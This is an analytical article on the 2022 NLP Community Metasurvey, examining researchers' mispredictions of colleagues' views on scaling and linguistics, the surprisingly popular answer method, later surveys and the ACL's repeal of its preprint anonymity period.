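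The results for the milder statement on scale give some support to the wording explanation. The average prediction of how many would say the field focused too much on scale was almost exactly the value on the fitted line, so without the extreme wording, almost none of the error was left unexplained. But the ranking question used no extreme wording either, and respondents still expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular choice. Wording probably enlarged the scaling gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

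### Projecting one's own view

People often assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call false consensus. One could test for it by comparing the predictions of respondents who agreed with a statement with those of respondents who disagreed. Michael and colleagues collected the necessary answers, but they don't make this comparison in either version of their paper. Outsiders can't make it because the team promised respondents to publish only statistical aggregates. Publishing two average predictions per statement, one from each side, would allow the comparison and keep that promise.

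The overall averages can't distinguish projection from caution. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of how much people share the same concepts, participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Suppose NLP researchers did the same, with those who agreed with a statement predicting 67% agreement and those who disagreed predicting 33%. The average prediction would be 63% for the benchmark statement and 62% for the statement about industry's most-cited papers. The actual averages were 65% and 64%.

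The rule does worse on the statements that caution also fails to explain. It gives 50% for linguistic structure, where respondents predicted 38%, and 39% for scaling maximalism, where they predicted 47%.

The averages limit how much respondents could have projected their own views on scaling onto their colleagues. Suppose every scaling maximalist chose the highest range, which counts as 90%. Ignoring the few respondents who took no side, the other 83% must have predicted about 38% on average to bring the overall figure to 47%. If the maximalists guessed lower, the others must have guessed higher. People who rejected scaling maximalism therefore expected it, on average, to be at least twice as popular as it was, which is the opposite of assuming that everyone agreed with them.

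## What the results can be used to claim

On most statements, NLP researchers agreed with one another more than they expected to. The survey only partly supports the claim that the field had a hidden consensus. It would take other evidence to show that the field still has one or that the consensus was right.

### Hidden majorities

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group are wrong about what most of the group thinks. In the best-known cases, people also go along with the majority they imagine. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that Princeton students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student was. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs their experiments, students with this misperception took less action and felt more alienated. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes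 how most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did, which kept some of their wives out of work.

Only two of the NLP statements strictly fit this pattern, with a clear majority on one side of 50% and the average prediction on the other: that most NLP research is scientifically dubious (67% agreed, 48% predicted), and that linguistics or cognitive science will inspire a top system of 2030 (61% agreed, 42% predicted). On benchmarks and interdisciplinary work, respondents underestimated the size of the majority but, on average, still predicted a majority.

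Scaling maximalism is a borderline case. On average, respondents expected 53% to reject it, but 83% did. Since predictions varied widely, many of those who rejected it probably thought they were in the minority, but the published average can't show how many. It is also unknown whether they kept quiet about their doubts, because the questionnaire covered only beliefs.

Michael and colleagues mostly blame public debate for the errors. They suggest that talk about scaling didn't reflect the wider field, and that opponents of the ACL's anonymity rule were overrepresented in the arguments on Twitter. They also think that critics of the field's scientific standards may speak up too little, while people who are pessimistic about NLP's effect on the world may be too prominent. All of this could be true, but Michael and colleagues did not count who was saying what, and almost any error in the predictions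 could be explained by supposing that critics spoke up too little or too much. They asked respondents about their Twitter use, so they could have checked whether people who followed the debate there made worse predictions, but the conference paper doesn't report that comparison.

Their explanation for the shortage of interdisciplinary work, that few researchers know how to do it well, would be easier to test. Someone could ask researchers whether they had tried such work and what stopped them, but the questionnaire had no such question.

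There is some indirect evidence that public debate is a poor guide to researchers' views. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey emailed to 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, despite its prominence in the media and in policy. But the survey did not ask researchers what they thought their colleagues worried about, so the result doesn't show that public debate had misled them about their colleagues' views.

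### A field without two camps

If researchers had divided into a camp for scale and a camp against it, their answers to one question would have helped predict their answers to others. Michael and colleagues checked this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely the answers to two questions rise and fall together.

The strongest correlation between statements in different sections of the survey was 0.43, between the view that private firms have too much influence and the view that the field focuses too much on scale. Respondents who thought a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to see progress toward AGI (0.42) and to accept scaling maximalism (0.30), and less likely to think linguistic structure necessary (−0.38). Michael and colleagues call the two ends of this pattern the "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions (LM stands for language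 model). These correlations are only moderate. Even for the strongest, one answer accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other (0.43² ≈ 0.18).

The NLP Community Metasurvey also includes a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers on which respondents differ most, then the next such combination, and so on. The analysis used 101 numbers per person, made up of answers scored from −1 for "disagree" to 1 for "agree" and demographic details coded as yes-or-no items.

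The first component looks like a dispute about scale. People at one end think language models can understand language, and don't think that the carbon footprint is a major concern, that the field focuses too much on scale, or that linguistic structure is necessary. But this component explains only 11.7% of the variance. The next three explain 5.5%, 5.2% and 4.0%, and it takes 34 components to reach 80%.

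The 11.7% probably understates the division a little, because only 32 of the 101 numbers are opinions about the statements, and a dispute about scale could not explain much of the variation in where people live or how they heard about the survey. But the modest correlations between the statements also suggest that the division is limited. Many people held combinations of views that fit neither camp. For example, 37% of those who did not think AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers still thought that recent work was a significant step toward it.

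### Researchers' views since ChatGPT

The survey by Michael and colleagues closed before ChatGPT was released, so its percentages describe researchers' views before they had seen it. With 327 respondents, it is the largest of the recent surveys of the NLP community listed in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). The smallest listed had 135 respondents, and the 2026 paper itself reports on 155 researchers.

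The closest successor is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), a survey that collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in NLP, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models were intelligent, and about 40% thought future systems using similar technology would be. About half of postdocs and students called current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed.

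Højer and colleagues also see a change since 2022 in views on whether language models understand language, but the evidence for it is weak. Respondents to the 2022 survey split evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language. In the later survey, only about a third ticked "understanding" as something current systems lacked. That survey covered a different mix of fields, and respondents who left the box unticked did not necessarily think that current systems understand, since 47% also left "embodiment" unticked even though chatbots have no bodies.

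The nearest comparison on scaling is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. For a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That resembles the 83% who rejected scaling maximalism in 2022, but the questions differ. Someone could expect scaling to solve every practical language problem and still doubt that it would lead to AGI.

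In 2022, 36% of respondents found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The 2024 figure of 3% on existential risk doesn't show that this concern collapsed, because a person can find a catastrophe plausible and still worry more about misuse or misinformation.

In a few later surveys, researchers also predicted their colleagues' answers, though on other subjects. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Their median estimate of the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034 was 25%. They tended to think their colleagues expected such systems sooner than those colleagues did, which resembles the 2022 error on scaling. But when asked to give a year for a fixed probability, the researchers estimated their group's answer accurately.

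In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts were asked what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one was created, and they also estimated their peers' median answer. AI research and policy experts guessed 53.9%, and the true median was 57.5%. Three other groups of experts also guessed too low, by 4 to 9 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the true medians were between 55% and 66%, so a cautious guess near the middle of the scale would have done well.

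Højer and colleagues asked respondents a simpler question: how widely their colleagues shared their notion of intelligence. About 45% thought more of their peers would agree with them than disagree, 20% thought they were in the minority, and 35% were unsure. These answers can't show by how many percentage points respondents were wrong. None of the three surveys repeated the 2022 prediction questions about scaling or linguistics, and nobody has shown whether those misperceptions persist.

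### The surprisingly popular answer

A gap between predicted and actual support might also be evidence about who is right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular one.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it as a large, historic city in the state, while a minority say no because they know the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, but those who say no expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore too high, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

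The same thing happens in an idealised version with numbers. Suppose that two thirds of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 20 in 21 would say yes if it were. People know these rates but not which case is real, and they start out thinking, by odds of 7 to 5, that Philadelphia is the capital. Someone whose own hunch is yes should then be two-thirds confident, and should predict this share of yes votes:

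2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or about 86%.

Someone whose hunch is no should give Philadelphia only a one-sixth chance, and should predict

1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or about 71%.

Two thirds of people vote yes, but both predictions are higher, so "no" is more common than predicted. The argument depends on each answer being more common when it is true than when it is false.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. For most of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, so the rule had few opportunities to overturn a majority.

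These questions all had checkable answers. Later researchers tried the rule on forecasts, including those of American football games, and Michael and colleagues describe the findings as positive but "more mixed".

The rule favours rejecting scaling maximalism in the NLP survey, but so does a simple majority vote. The rule contradicts the majority on only three of the 32 statements: that governments should regulate NLP systems, that most research on text generation is on the wrong track, and that most research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track. The gaps on those three are between 4 and 7 points, small enough that the coarse prediction ranges could affect the result. The rule would also break the tie on whether linguistic structure is necessary, in favour of yes.

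Michael and colleagues decline to treat the surprisingly popular answers as true. Many of the statements are about what researchers ought to do, which a vote can't settle. Others are forecasts, and it is unclear whether NLP researchers' combined opinions predict the future reliably. The rule works best when a well-informed minority knows a fact that others don't, such as that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Nobody in 2022 had that kind of knowledge about what scaling would achieve by 2100.

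Prelec and colleagues warn that their rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading. Researchers who read the same papers and work with the same models could easily share a blind spot.

### The forecasts in December 2026

The scaling statement allowed for any computing power and data that could exist this century, so it is still open. But it has held up better than its 17% support would suggest. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, while much of the method has stayed the same. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that practically all language models are still built on the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017. There has been little evidence so far for people who rejected the statement because they expected progress to require a different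 kind of network soon.

The leading systems, however, differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that the best models also used new techniques such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback based on written principles. Developers have since built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* cites advances in such methods, which use extra computation when the model answers.

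Whether such methods count against the statement depends on what "established existing techniques" means, and the statement's wording doesn't settle that. A scaling maximalist could say that the methods rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results and was decades old in 2022, and that they work because companies apply them on a huge scale. A critic could say that the new idea was working out how to apply reinforcement learning to language models.

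Linguistics has contributed less to these systems than many respondents expected it would need to. The Transformer has no hand-written grammar or built-in graph of meanings. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) argues for the claim in its title, and criticises linguists who judge the models by how well they fit the theories of generative grammar. If Lupyan is right, much of what NLP researchers wanted to build did not require explicit linguistic structure. But the survey statement was only that "some important" problems would need it, with no deadline, so one unsolved problem would be enough to leave the statement open.

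The statement about the most-cited systems of 2030 has a date but may still be hard to judge, because people can disagree about what counts as "clear inspiration" from linguistics or cognitive science. For example, reinforcement learning developed partly alongside psychologists' models of how animals learn. A generous judge might count that, while a stricter one might say it was an old influence on computer science and not what the statement meant.

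The forecast that industry will produce the most-cited papers runs until 2032. Since 86% of respondents agreed with it, a failure would count heavily against the field's collective judgement. O'Donovan and colleagues write that AI research was rapidly becoming privatised in 2024, which favours the forecast, though companies can do more research while publishing less of it. Testing the forecast will require a rule for counting papers with authors from both companies and universities.

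The 30% who expected an "NLP winter" within ten years also have until 2032 to be proved right. As of December 2026 there has been no general collapse in AI funding, and O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI as attracting "vast investment". But the statement concerned funding and jobs in NLP specifically. If employers stop advertising NLP jobs and hire the same people to work on AI, observers could disagree about whether the field is in a winter or a boom.

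### What happened to the anonymity rule

The ACL acted against the survey majority on one question, where 63% backed restrictions on sharing papers under review. In 2022, its rules barred authors from posting a preprint under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until they received a decision.

ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* later asked the community about two changes that "amount to canceling the anonymity period". On January 12, 2024, ACL adopted a working group's recommendations and dropped the period, starting with the February 15 deadline. Reviewers still receive papers without the authors' names, but authors may post and discuss their papers elsewhere at any time. ACL Rolling Review, the society's shared reviewing system, said it would give priority to reviews by people who didn't know who the authors were.

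This doesn't prove that the ACL ignored its members. The 63% figure came from a self-selected 5% of active authors, and the statement they agreed with was about restrictions in general. A respondent could agree with it and still think this particular rule worked badly.

Some evidence suggests that it did. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) surveyed 75 NLP researchers and interviewed 14 of them in late 2025. Most participants were indifferent to the repeal or supported it. One student pointed out that well-resourced groups could get around the old rule by finishing their papers a month early and posting them before the period began.

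The concern behind the rule remains, though. Pranav and colleagues tracked 46,923 papers and found that the share with a preprint available during review rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 47.8% in 2025. The institutions that published most did this more often than the rest. In 2025, their rate was 52%, compared with 36% for the lowest tier. Reviewers who knew the authors gave higher scores to papers from elite institutions, but not to papers from elsewhere. In the survey, 76% agreed that public preprints give authors at well-resourced institutions an advantage.
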